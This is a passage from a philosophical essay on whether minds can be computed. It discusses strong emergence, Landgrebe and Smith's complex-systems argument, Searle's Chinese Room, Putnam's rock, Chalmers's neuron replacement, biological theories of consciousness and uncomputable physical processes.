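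### Strong emergence

A more radical view is that minds obey laws of their own, which nobody could derive from the laws of physics. The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad defended a version of it in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925). He imagined a mathematical archangel who knows everything about the structure of ammonia and can do any calculation. Broad thought the archangel could work out what ammonia does to the lining of the nose, but not predict its smell. Only someone who had smelled it would know, and the link between the structure and the smell would have to be a separate law of nature.

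In a 2006 essay, Chalmers called this *strong* emergence and distinguished it from weak emergence. The patterns in the Game of Life are weakly emergent. They surprise people who know only the rules, but anyone with enough patience can deduce the patterns from those rules. A strongly emergent phenomenon arises from physical processes, but facts about it don't follow from the physical facts even in principle. Chalmers thought consciousness was the only clear example.

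This kind of emergence could take two forms. If the extra laws only link experiences to brain states, they belong to g. The particles in the brain would then move exactly as physics predicts, and a computer could reproduce all of the woman's behaviour, though its programmers could not deduce what anything felt like to her. But if the emergent property also changes how particles move, F is wrong as physicists have written it, and a simulation based on ordinary physics would gradually become inaccurate.

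Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument challenges the view that emergent minds have physical effects. Suppose that a woman's thirst is something over and above her brain activity, and that it makes her reach for a glass. If every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause, some activity in her nerves was already enough to move her arm. It would be strange if every deliberate movement had two separate sufficient causes, like the death of a man whom two marksmen happen to shoot at the same instant. The argument concludes that the thirst does not move her arm. The emergentist has to say that thirst is identical with brain activity, that it has no physical effects, or that physical causes are sometimes not sufficient.

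Kim's critics reply that the thirst could not have been absent while the nerve activity was exactly the same, so the two are not like two marksmen. This reply helps someone who thinks that the mental necessarily depends on the physical, but it helps Broad less, because he thinks the connection is an extra law that might have been different.

Kim's first two options leave F unchanged. The third changes F, but that does not make it uncomputable. Broad thought that emergent properties appear according to fixed laws, and a program could include an extra law as easily as an extra force. So the emergentist, like the believer in souls, must also claim that no Turing machine can follow the extra law. There is also little evidence for extra laws. Broad's examples included chemical compounds, whose properties he thought nobody could deduce from those of their elements, but within a few years quantum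 mechanics began to explain chemical bonds.

Many philosophers still think there is more to the mind than physics. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 52% of the 1,733 philosophers who answered the question accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind, 32% accepted or leaned towards non-physicalism, and 17% gave some other answer. These figures concern premise 2 of the argument from physics. They don't measure support for computability, because a non-physicalist who thinks that experiences have no physical effects can accept that a computer could predict everything people say and do.

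### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith avoid these difficulties by being materialists. In their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, they argued that artificial general intelligence is impossible because mathematics can't adequately model the systems that produce intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend this conclusion against critics. (The paper also attacks the benchmark tests on which AI developers rely, but that is a separate matter.)

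They distinguish "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture, from complex systems such as organisms. Simon lists seven features that make a system complex on their account: its parts and their types change over time; the parts play different roles; several of the basic physical forces act together; it is non-ergodic; it draws on outside energy; its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting; and it is chaotic. The 2026 paper focuses on non-ergodicity.

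A process is ergodic, roughly, if following one case for long enough gives the same averages as looking at many cases at once. Throwing one die six thousand times and throwing six thousand dice once should both give an average of about 3.5. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. Averaged across many players, wealth grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a single player who keeps playing typically loses about 5% a round, because one win and one loss together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and the square root of 0.9 is about 0.949.

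If many people each start with £100, then after two rounds a quarter of them will have £225, half will have £90 and a quarter will have £36. The average is £110.25, although three quarters of the players have lost money, and the gap between the average and what most players have widens quickly with further rounds.

| Rounds | Average wealth of all players | Wealth of a player with equal wins and losses |
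|---|---|---|
| 2 | £110.25 | £90.00 |
| 20 | £265.33 | £34.87 |
| 100 | £13,150 | £0.52 |

After a hundred rounds, only about 14% of players are ahead. A few enormous fortunes account for the high average, and someone who used that average to predict her own future would probably be ruined.

The gamble illustrates non-ergodicity well, but it is also very easy to model. Every figure in the table comes from a short calculation, and a computer could give the probability of every possible result. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this reply and warn that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. They can fairly say so, but it means that non-ergodicity alone doesn't put a process beyond mathematics, and their argument must rest mostly on other features of organisms.

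Whether a process is ergodic also depends on what one measures, as their own definition allows. A player's wealth is non-ergodic, but the multipliers are ergodic, since over a long game almost everyone gets 1.5 about half the time. An observer who recorded multipliers instead of wealth would soon learn the rules. Their argument succeeds only if no such ergodic quantity underlies human behaviour, and non-ergodicity in observable behaviour can't establish that.

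Landgrebe and Smith apply the idea to machine learning. A learning program adjusts itself until it makes few errors on a sample of past cases. Low error on the sample predicts low error on future cases only if those cases come from the same probability distribution as the sample. Because people and their surroundings keep changing, Landgrebe and Smith conclude that nobody can collect an adequate sample of intelligent behaviour.

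Landgrebe and Smith use the same point against appeals to the universal approximation theorem. According to this theorem, a neural network with a single, large enough hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. They reply that the theorem doesn't show that training will find the right network, that it covers only fixed functions on bounded regions, and that a changing system may not provide a stable function to approximate. The first reply is clearly right. The last has less force against the output reading, for the same reason as the objection from interactive computation. Whatever changes the woman's answers becomes part of her history of inputs, so the function from histories to responses need not change. Such a function would be very hard to learn from examples, since no one's history ever repeats, but this does not make it uncomputable.

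### The equations that nobody has

Landgrebe and Smith object that the argument from physics, including Deutsch's principle, takes the equations and the starting state for granted. A simulation of a brain would need the forces among roughly 10²⁶ particles, their initial quantum state, and the environment with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody has such a model or could make the measurements it would require.

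But they also say they are not claiming that a complex system's dynamics are "uncomputable once known". Their view is that the necessary models can't be obtained in practice, which they say is compatible with simulability in principle. This is a large concession, because the simulation reading concerns whether a suitable program exists, and they don't deny that one does.

Elsewhere in the paper they write that processes which cannot be mathematically modelled are not computable. That can't be right if "computable" has its usual meaning. For example, we can define a function that gives 1 for every input if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and 0 for every input if it is false. This function is computable because one of two very short programs computes it, though nobody yet knows which one. Similarly, a brain's dynamics could be computable even if no scientist ever discovered the equations or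 measured the starting state.

Their argument is therefore best understood as one about engineering. Even if a program that simulates a mind exists, and someone could build hardware to run it, there might be no way to find the program. Chandaria and colleagues' three claims about simulating minds do not cover this problem.

### Is a perfect model necessary?

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, doubts that the argument succeeds even as one about engineering. He finds that Landgrebe and Smith's book mixes the claim that there are no *known* mathematical methods for modelling complex systems with the claim that there *cannot* be any. The book cites the halting problem as an example of mathematical impossibility, but its unsolvability has been proved, and Rapaport finds no comparable proof in the book. Landgrebe and Smith also cite the physicists Werner Heisenberg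 and Richard Feynman as having ruled out the revolution in mathematics that such modelling would need, and Rapaport answers that hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus either.

He also complains that they come close to making their conclusion true by definition. If a complex system is one that nobody can model well enough to predict reliably, it is trivial that nobody can predict complex systems reliably. Even if the brain as a whole is complex in this sense, it is an open question whether thinking is.

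Rapaport's main objection is that artificial intelligence doesn't need a perfect model of anyone. Human drivers have accidents, so a self-driving car doesn't need a mathematical proof of safety. People sometimes misunderstand a cry for help in an emergency, and many miss puns. Human ability varies, and a program would only have to fall somewhere within that range. He adds that every useful model leaves things out, and that a mind that tried to take in everything about its surroundings would be too overwhelmed to act.

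Landgrebe and Smith have denied that their argument requires a perfect model. They think that nobody can model even a foraging parrot in a new situation, at any level of exactness. This states their position better, but it makes the lack of a proof more serious. One can imagine a proof that exact prediction is impossible, because chaotic systems are so sensitive to small errors. It is much harder to see how anyone could prove that every approximation, however loose, must fail to behave intelligently.

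Simon reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing a particular brain from the type of thing it is. Forecasters can't predict which houses a given hurricane will hit several days from now, but they can build a model that behaves as hurricanes do. The model isn't flawed just because no real storm follows the path it simulates. Similarly, it may be impossible to build a program that makes every choice Simon would make, particularly when he has little basis for choosing, but that wouldn't prevent someone from building a program with human-level intelligence.

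Simon thinks artificial minds could still be minds even if they differed systematically from human ones. Early drum machines couldn't reproduce the tiny irregularities in a human drummer's timing, but people made music with them anyway. This comparison supports the possibility of artificial intelligence better than it supports the output reading, which requires a match with human responses. But a computer only needs to match the probabilities of a person's responses, and chaos in a noisy brain need not prevent that.

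Simon also considers an argument he draws from the book, though Landgrebe and Smith have since disowned his version of it. The argument is that people cope with a world full of systems that no computer can model adequately, so their brains must be doing something other than computing. Simon replies that this depends on what "cope" means. If it means acting as well as someone with accurate models of the weather and the stock market could, people don't cope, since they pack both an umbrella and sun cream, and most investors fail to beat the market. If it only means getting by, simple rules of thumb may be enough, and computers can follow those.

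Landgrebe and Smith still hold that the human brain can respond appropriately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. But they are materialists, so they must accept that a physical system has this ability and that evolution produced that system without a mathematical model. Perhaps engineers can't do the same, but the reason would then have to lie in how they work, since a finite piece of matter can evidently perform the task.

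### Organisms without a fixed list of states

A group of theoretical biologists makes the deeper objection that there may be no complete list of the states an organism can be in. If they are right, one can't define F, let alone compute it.

The tradition began with Robert Rosen's *Life Itself* (1991). A cell uses enzymes to turn food into materials, and uses some of those materials to replace enzymes that wear out. The machinery that makes the enzymes also wears out, and the cell replaces that too. Everything in the cell that produces something is itself a product of the cell, whereas most of a factory's machines come from elsewhere. Rosen called this property of the cell closure to efficient causation, and argued that any system with it must have at least one model that no Turing machine can simulate. Very roughly, the functions produce one another in a circle, so a programmer seems to have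 nowhere to start writing them down.

Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho concluded in 2006 that some of Rosen's central notions are ill defined and that his proof is wrong. In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed this kind of closure in the lambda calculus, one of Church's original definitions of computability. Functions in the lambda calculus can take and return other functions, so they can form a circle in which each produces the next. Circular organisation alone is evidently no obstacle to computability, though Mossio and his co-authors left open whether other features of life might be uncomputable.

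The biologist Stuart Kauffman thinks that no one could list in advance all the uses of a screwdriver, which can turn screws, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. Evolution finds new uses for parts of the body in a similar way. Fish, for example, evolved a swim bladder, which controls their depth in the water, from the lungs of earlier fish. Kauffman thinks that a biologist who had listed every relevant feature of those earlier fish would not have included "controls depth". In a 2022 paper, Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Kauffman applied this idea to artificial intelligence, arguing that organisms notice and exploit new opportunities, whereas an algorithm can't go beyond the possibilities that its program and data already define.

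This is a plausible account of how biologists have to work, but uses and functions are descriptions, so they belong with g. The rule F applies to the physical state. The atoms of a screwdriver obey the same laws whether it is turning a screw or holding a door open, so a simulation that tracked the atoms would not need a list of uses. Kauffman's allies can answer that an organism takes in and loses matter, so even the list of its particles keeps changing. But weather forecasters already handle this by using a fixed grid of cells that air flows in and out of, and a simulation of a body and its surroundings could work the same way.

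An unlimited number of uses also doesn't rule out an algorithm that finds them. A short program can print every finite string of letters in order of length, so it will eventually print each English description of a use for a screwdriver. Almost everything else it prints will be nonsense. The hard part is recognising the few ideas worth trying when the door keeps blowing shut. In 2024, Jaeger and several colleagues argued that judging what is relevant can't be reduced to following rules. They may be right that no fixed set of rules explains how people do it, which would count against the explanatory reading. To refute the simulation reading, they would also have to show that when the brain judges what is relevant, it does something physical that no Turing machine can approximate.

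## The argument that computing a mind does not produce one

Suppose a computer simulates the woman's brain so well that it also answers "Sydney" and then corrects itself. Anyone who accepts the sufficiency reading will say that the computer is thinking about Australia and feels embarrassed. Fitz (2025) states one version of this view in *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, where any computational system capable of "second-order perception" could be conscious, whatever it is made of.

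Searle accepts that a computer could simulate the brain but denies that the simulation would have a mind. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), he separated three questions: whether the brain is a digital computer, whether the mind is a program, and whether a digital computer can simulate the brain. These correspond fairly closely to the explanatory, sufficiency and simulation readings. He believed that a thought experiment he had published in 1980 showed that the mind is not a program.

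### The Chinese Room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one such story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. People who hear this will say that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's programs could give the same answer using stored information about restaurants, and some researchers claimed that the programs literally understood the stories.

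Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined carrying out a computer program by hand. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a book of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, but the rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to others, based only on their shapes. To the people outside, one batch is a story, another is a set of questions about it, and the symbols he hands out are answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand the story. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand the story either.

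Bishop (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it*, sets out the argument as follows:

1. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics. (Rules about the shapes of symbols don't give the symbols a meaning.)
2. Programs are formal. (They consist of such rules.)
3. Minds have content. (Thoughts are about things, such as hamburgers.)
4. Therefore programs are not minds.

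The room supports the first premise. Searle intended the argument to cover every possible program, however it produces its answers.

Researchers at Berkeley argued that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle called this the systems reply. Similarly, the woman knows where Canberra is, though no single neuron in her head does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

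This answer assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing that happens inside him can amount to understanding it. Searle's opponents can say that the man now contains two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replies that the Chinese system knows only that one squiggle follows another. But that describes what the man knows about the symbols, and the dispute is over whether the Chinese system knows more.

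It is also hard to know how far to trust the intuition that nothing in the room understands, which arises partly because readers picture a man with a few sheets of paper. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so a man simulating one by hand, at one neuron per second, would need about 2,700 years to update them all once.

### Robots and water pipes

Researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols would be connected to the things they stand for. Searle responded by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and still doesn't understand what the symbols mean.

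Supporters of the robot reply never claimed that the man inside the robot would understand the symbols. An externalist about mental content can say that the symbols are about hamburgers because of how they are connected to hamburgers, regardless of what the man knows. But Searle is right that the reply concedes that running the right program is not enough by itself if the symbols need these connections. A defender of the sufficiency reading would have to add the connections as a requirement.

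The brain-simulator reply matters most for the argument from physics. According to this reply, a computer that copied the firing of every neuron in a native Chinese speaker's brain would understand Chinese if the speaker does. Searle responds by imagining the man operating a system of water pipes with one connection for each synapse. The man looks up which valves to turn, and the right Chinese answer eventually comes out. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, so copying the pattern of firing must leave out whatever enables a brain to produce thoughts. He adds that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

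A computer that simulates a pocket calculator really adds, because adding only requires getting from the right inputs to the right outputs in a suitable way. To use the rainstorm against the sufficiency reading, Searle would first need to show that understanding is more like getting wet than like adding. Chandaria and colleagues similarly conclude that his argument about simulation assumes an answer to the question in dispute.

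Searle says that brains are machines that think, and that someone might build an artificial thinking machine, perhaps with a different chemistry. He compares this to asking whether something chemically different from chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. People sometimes take him to be saying that machines can't think, but he denies only that a machine could think just because it runs a certain program. It would also need the brain's power to produce thoughts. He doesn't identify which features of the brain provide that power, so his view gives an engineer little to test.

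### Does computation depend on an observer?

Searle's 1990 objection was more radical. In The New York Review of Books, he called it a natural extension of the Chinese Room. He said the room had shown that semantics is not intrinsic to syntax, and he was now arguing that syntax is not intrinsic to physics. *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996) distinguishes the earlier claim, that a machine's physical states don't determine what its symbols mean, from the later one, that the machine has no symbols at all unless somebody treats its states as symbols. For example, physics describes a laptop's voltages, but engineers decided which voltages would count as 1 and which as 0.

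Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. A wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must match the structure of the program. If that is all it takes to run a program, then nearly everything is a digital computer, including the brain. And if running the right program is enough to have a mind, the wall has a mind too.

### Putnam's construction

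Putnam had already given a precise argument of this kind in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. He argued that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a finite number of states and a table of rules for moving between them, like a Turing machine without the tape. An open system is one exposed to outside influences such as light and gravity.

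Bishop illustrates the idea with a simple machine that Turing described in 1950. Its arm moves once per clock tick, from 12 o'clock to 4 o'clock, then to 8 o'clock, and then back to 12. These positions are the machine's states, A, B and C, and its rules are that A leads to B, B leads to C, and C leads to A.

Now take a rock. Its surroundings are always affecting it slightly, so Putnam assumes that it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Call its states at six successive ticks *r*₀ to *r*₅, and match them with the states of the automaton:

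| Tick | State of the rock | State of the automaton |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *r*₀ | A |
| 1 | *r*₁ | B |
| 2 | *r*₂ | C |
| 3 | *r*₃ | A |
| 4 | *r*₄ | B |
| 5 | *r*₅ | C |

We can now define "the rock is in A" to mean that it is in *r*₀ or *r*₃, and define B and C in the same way. The rock then obeys all three rules for as long as the table lasts. This could fail if the rock repeated a state. For example, if *r*₄ were identical to *r*₀, the same state would have to count as both A and B.

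The method works for an automaton with any number of states, so a program that simulates a brain is no harder to find in the rock than Turing's moving arm. Putnam had proposed in the 1960s that mental states are computational states, but he now concluded that they can't be.

### What the rock would have done

Chalmers replied in "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" (1996) that a system implements an automaton only if it would also have followed the automaton's rules in situations that never arose.

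Turing's machine also has a brake that holds the arm in place when applied. Suppose nobody applied the brake during the six ticks. If someone had applied it just after tick 3, the arm would have stayed in A. Putnam's table doesn't cover this possibility, because it lists only the states the rock actually went through. Even over five moves there are 32 possible sequences of brake positions, and the table covers only one. Searle's wall has the same problem, since a computer running WordStar would have displayed a different letter if the user had pressed a different key.

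Chalmers showed that this condition isn't strict enough by itself, because any object containing a clock and a dial would satisfy it for every automaton that takes no input. So he also required the states to have the right internal structure. A computer's overall state consists of the values in many separate memory cells, and its program determines how the next value of each cell depends on the others. If a program uses a hundred cells, anything that runs it must have a hundred distinct parts that influence one another in the corresponding way. There is no reason to expect a rock or a wall to have such parts.

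*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) lists Piccinini and Chalmers among those who resist the conclusion that computation depends on the observer. Searle thought that stricter definitions of computation would not help, because an observer would still have to treat physical states as symbols. He is right that some choices are up to us. Suppose a circuit gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. It computes "and" if we call the high voltage 1, and "or" if we call it 0. But the output depends on the inputs in the same way whichever label we choose. The sufficiency reading requires only this pattern of dependence, which exists without an observer.

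### Dancing with pixies

Bishop has tried to revive Putnam's objection in an argument specifically about consciousness, which he calls "Dancing with Pixies". Suppose a robot is conscious for one minute because of the program it runs, and a recorder stores all its inputs during that minute. Given those inputs, the program could have gone through only one sequence of states.

For example, if the brake on Turing's machine is on for the first tick and off afterwards, the machine goes through A, A, B, C, A, B. We can match these to *r*₀ to *r*₅ as before. We can also match the robot's states during that minute to those of a rock. If going through the sequence made the robot conscious, the rock was conscious too, and so was every other open system. Bishop finds this absurd and concludes that no machine is conscious purely because it executes a program. Panpsychists, who think that consciousness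 is everywhere, might be less troubled, but presumably most of them would not say that every rock has every possible experience.

Chalmers can repeat that the robot would have behaved differently if its inputs had been different, but it is unclear why that should affect what it feels now. Campero and colleagues summarise the worry by saying that computation is "counterfactually loaded" and consciousness isn't. Suppose that, before the minute begins, an engineer disconnects every circuit the robot is not going to use. The same events happen during the minute, but the robot no longer meets Chalmers's first condition. It would be strange if disconnecting unused circuits had removed its experience.

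The requirement about structure gives a better answer. Even during that one minute, the robot's memory cells were affecting one another in a definite pattern, and no parts of the rock did the same. Bishop's argument therefore works against someone who thinks a bare sequence of overall states is enough for consciousness, but not against Chalmers. But this answer also creates a problem, because it makes consciousness depend on how the parts of a machine actually interact, and the parts of an ordinary computer interact very differently from neurons, even when the computer is simulating them.

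### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers also gave the best-known positive argument for sufficiency. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace one of the woman's neurons with a chip that responds to its neighbours exactly as the neuron did. The rest of her brain carries on as before, so she says and does the same things. The surgeons then replace her other neurons one by one until her whole brain consists of chips.

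If she ends up with no experiences, they must have disappeared either suddenly or gradually. It is hard to believe that changing one neuron in 86 billion could end them suddenly. If they faded gradually, then at some stage she looked at a ripe strawberry, experienced the palest pink, and sincerely insisted that she saw bright red. She would have been attentive and rational, yet wrong about nearly everything she was experiencing. Chalmers finds this very implausible, so he concludes that her experiences would not fade.

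He thinks consciousness is strongly emergent, so he regards its link with organisation as an extra law of nature. Campero and colleagues point out that a dualist can therefore also believe in conscious computers.

In Searle's version of the replacement, the patient realises that she is going blind and wants to say so, but hears her own voice say that it sees a red object. This doesn't fit Chalmers's case. Her remaining neurons receive the same signals as before and so behave the same way, which means that nothing in her brain changes in a way that could correspond to the thought "I'm going blind". The other possibility, that she goes blind without ever noticing, involves no contradiction. Some patients with brain damage do deny that they are blind, but unlike hers, their reasoning about it is impaired.

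Biological critics usually reject an earlier step, the assumption that a chip could take over from a neuron. Neurons exchange chemicals as well as electrical pulses, and they affect the fluid and electric fields around them. If the chip copies only the pulses, the neighbouring cells may start to behave differently, and the woman may then notice. If it has to copy everything its neighbours can detect, it begins to look more like an artificial cell than a chip. An argument that artificial cells could support consciousness would not contradict Searle's view.

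A defender of Chalmers could design a chip that calculates everything the neuron would do and has a small device on its surface to release the right chemicals. Once two neighbouring neurons have been replaced, their chips could exchange numbers instead of chemicals, making the devices between them unnecessary. This seems possible in principle if the simulation reading is true. The critic then has to say that the woman's experiences fade as the chemicals disappear, even though her behaviour stays the same.

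### Being alive

Several recent theorists think that consciousness depends on more than the pattern of signals. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who co-wrote the report by Chandaria and colleagues, links it to staying alive. On his "beast machine" theory, the brain constantly predicts the state of the body, including its heart rate, blood sugar and hormones, because an animal that fails to control these will die. Feelings and moods are how the animal experiences these predictions. They help regulate the body, so an animal feels bad when its condition is wrong for its circumstances.

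Seth developed this into a challenge to the idea of conscious AI in papers from 2025 and 2026, which have drawn published commentaries. According to Chandaria and colleagues, he distinguishes two positions. On the weaker one, consciousness needs living material only because nothing else can carry out the right functions. On the stronger one, the material also matters in its own right, and Seth develops a version of this too. A computational functionalist will reply that regulating a body is just how consciousness evolved on Earth. The dispute is hard to settle because every uncontroversial example of a conscious being is an animal.

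According to Chandaria and colleagues, Milinkovic and Aru (2026) hold that the brain computes, but not in the way digital computers do. Engineers design digital computers so that programmers can ignore the transistors. Milinkovic and Aru argue that in a brain, ion channels, cells and brain-wide rhythms affect one another so closely that a change at one scale alters the whole computation. The brain also works partly with continuous quantities, such as the flow of ions through fluid. They conclude that the brain's algorithm can't be separated from the material that carries it out. In their view, consciousness may require this kind of computation, but something non-biological might also perform it.

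This view combines a form of the explanatory reading with doubts about digital machines. It doesn't refute the simulation reading, because a program can include several scales at once and approximate continuous quantities, such as the voltage across a membrane. Milinkovic and Aru could accept this and still say the program describes the brain's kind of computation without carrying it out.

The philosopher Ned Block (2025) has argued that consciousness might depend on the biological mechanisms that carry out a function as well as on the function itself. He calls this the "meat hypothesis". His evidence includes comb jellies, which may have been the first animals to branch off from the rest. In at least one stage of their lives, their nervous system is electrical, with chemical synapses only where it meets the environment. The other branch developed nervous systems that use both electrical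 and chemical signals, and it includes all the strong candidates for consciousness. This is suggestive, but it is a single comparison between two groups that differ in many other ways.

### Which level of organisation matters?

Chandaria and colleagues distinguish five levels of description, each more detailed than the one before, and suggest that many of these theorists are talking past one another because they describe the same system at different levels.

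| Level | What the description covers | A view on which this level matters |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | How the system responds to inputs | To be conscious is to behave in certain ways |
| Computational | The steps by which it processes information | Information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available |
| Intrinsic causal structure | How its physical parts affect one another | Integrated information theory |
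| Organismic | How it regulates and maintains itself | Seth's beast machine theory |
| Organism and environment | How it perceives and acts on its surroundings | Experience consists partly in knowing how things will look as one moves |

Two systems that match at one level also match at every level above it in the table, but they may differ at lower levels. The question is then how closely a machine has to match a person before it must share the person's experiences. Chandaria and colleagues treat Searle's and Block's claims about brain chemistry as limits on which materials could provide the organisation at a given level, not as a separate level.

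Integrated information theory shows how much the choice of level can matter. It measures how far a physical system affects itself as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately. Chandaria and colleagues describe a network of four units that scores 391.25 on this measure. A computer with 117 units that always produces the same outputs as the network scores less than 6. Behaviour alone would not distinguish the two systems, but according to the theory their experiences, if any, would be very different.

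The table also shows why a more detailed simulation might not help. A program could track every molecule in the woman's body, but the computer running it would still have no metabolism of its own. It would contain an accurate *description* of her organismic level but would itself be organised quite differently. Seth can therefore accept that she could be perfectly simulated and still deny that the simulation would feel anything.

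Chandaria and colleagues turn the levels into a model that combines evidence about a system with the credence one gives to each level. For current language models, the resulting probability of consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assumptions. They warn that this range shows how sensitive the answer is to the assumptions and is not an empirical estimate.

Distinguishing the levels clarifies the dispute, but it is hard to see what observation would settle it. If the output reading is true, some program would produce all the woman's answers, including her answers to questions about what she feels. It would output the claim that it was conscious whether or not it was, so that claim could not show that the computational level is the one that matters.

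### Intelligence and experience

Most of these objections, even if correct, would not limit what a machine can do. Chandaria and colleagues focus on subjective experience and see no logical reason why it must accompany intelligence. They suggest that the two may go together in practice, because some of the features that theorists associate with consciousness would also be useful for general intelligence, but they admit that this is speculative. If Seth or Block is right, a computer with no experiences might still solve every problem that the woman can.

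The Chinese Room is primarily about understanding, which is neither of these things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that a robot might have the consciousness of a dog without understanding language. Bishop brings experience back in by pointing out that the man in the room might give a suitable response to a joke in Chinese but would never find it funny. That is true, but the man also doesn't know what the joke says, and someone can understand a joke without being amused by it.

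Bishop also concludes that machines will always be worse than people at solving problems in general, because they don't understand anything. The Chinese Room can't support this conclusion, because Searle's argument begins by supposing that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. A machine that gave equally good answers would therefore be no evidence against him.

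## Whether the physics at work in the brain is computable

The argument from physics depends on premise 3, that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process to any desired accuracy. Mathematicians and physicists have described waves, materials and spacetimes in which something is uncomputable. To use one of these to show that premise 3 fails for brains, a critic has to show that it exists in nature and could affect how a brain works.

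### An uncomputable wave

In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards described a wave that starts with a computable shape and later has an uncomputable one. A shape is computable in this sense if a program can calculate its height at any given point to any required accuracy. The wave obeys the ordinary wave equation in three dimensions, as sound in still air approximately does.

A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose the wave starts at rest and its height depends only on the distance from a central point. If it travels one unit of distance per unit of time, the height at the centre at time t is

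u(t) = f(t) + t f′(t)

Here f(t) is the initial height at distance t from the centre, and f′(t) is the initial slope there. If the initial height at distance 2 is 0.001 and the slope is 1, the height at the centre at time 2 is 0.001 + 2 × 1 = 2.001. A tiny ripple can therefore have a large effect if it is steep enough.

A shape's slopes may be uncomputable even when its heights are computable. We can run all computer programs in parallel and, whenever program number *n* halts, add a ripple to the initial shape with a slope of 1/2ⁿ at distance 2. We make the ripple lower and narrower the later the program halts. We can then calculate the heights to any given accuracy by running the programs for a limited time, because ripples added later are too low to matter. But the slope at distance 2 is the sum of 1/2ⁿ over all the programs that ever halt. Its binary digits show which programs halt, so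 no program can calculate it, or the height at the centre at time 2, which depends on that slope. *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability of solutions* (2022) proves a similar result for the centre at time 2π.

Weihrauch and Zhong (1999), in *The Wave Propagator Is Turing Computable*, replied that the later wave is computable from the right information about the earlier one. A program that can look up the initial slopes as well as the heights can calculate the later heights. A program can also calculate the later wave if two waves count as close when, roughly, their heights and slopes are close on average. According to nLab's *computable physics*, the issue is which mathematical notion of computability suits physics.

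Weihrauch (2000), in *non-computable waves*, also considered three ways to build a "wave computer" that would beat a Turing machine:

- Someone could try to produce Pour-El and Richards's starting wave exactly. But this would require infinitely many conditions to hold, and measurements can only guarantee finitely many.
- Someone could produce a series of waves whose heights match the starting wave better and better. But the later waves need not approach the right result, because their slopes may be wrong.
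- Someone could match both the heights and the slopes. The later waves would then approach the right result, but no program can supply the slopes that the experimenter has to match.

Weihrauch concluded that such a computer is very unlikely, even under very idealised assumptions about measurement. Copeland and Shagrir still think the example shows that a physical law can turn computable conditions into uncomputable ones.

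A brain could hardly use such a wave, because the construction needs ever narrower ripples, and below the width of an atom there is no smooth fluid or tissue to carry them. When a nerve fibre isn't firing, the voltage along it also spreads somewhat like heat, so the narrowest ripples disappear first.

The problem does not arise in the same form in quantum mechanics, where predictions depend on averages over the whole state and not on its exact value at one point. A small error in the initial state also stays the same size as the state evolves. Baez proved his result about charged particles in this setting, in *Recursivity in Quantum Mechanics* (1983). He left open whether the possible energies of such systems are always computable, and no general method can solve a related question for some idealised materials.

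### Undecidable materials

Every material has a state of lowest possible energy. In a *gapped* material, reaching the next state takes at least some fixed amount of energy, however large the sample. In a *gapless* one, the possible energies of an infinitely large sample form a continuous range just above the lowest. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, proved that no program can always tell whether a material is gapped or gapless from a description of how its neighbouring atoms interact.

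They proved this by designing a material whose atoms encode a computation. The atoms form a flat square grid, and their interactions favour a pattern containing squares of ever larger sizes. Along one edge of each square, the atoms encode the complete history of a universal Turing machine running on a given input. Longer edges have room for longer runs. Each edge on which the machine halts adds a little energy.

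If the machine never halts, no edge incurs this energy penalty, and the material is gapless. If it halts, every large enough square incurs the penalty. The number of such squares grows with the area of the grid, so the total penalty becomes very large in a large sample. The material then has a different lowest-energy state, a simple one with a gap above it. A program that could always tell whether a material has a gap could therefore solve the halting problem.

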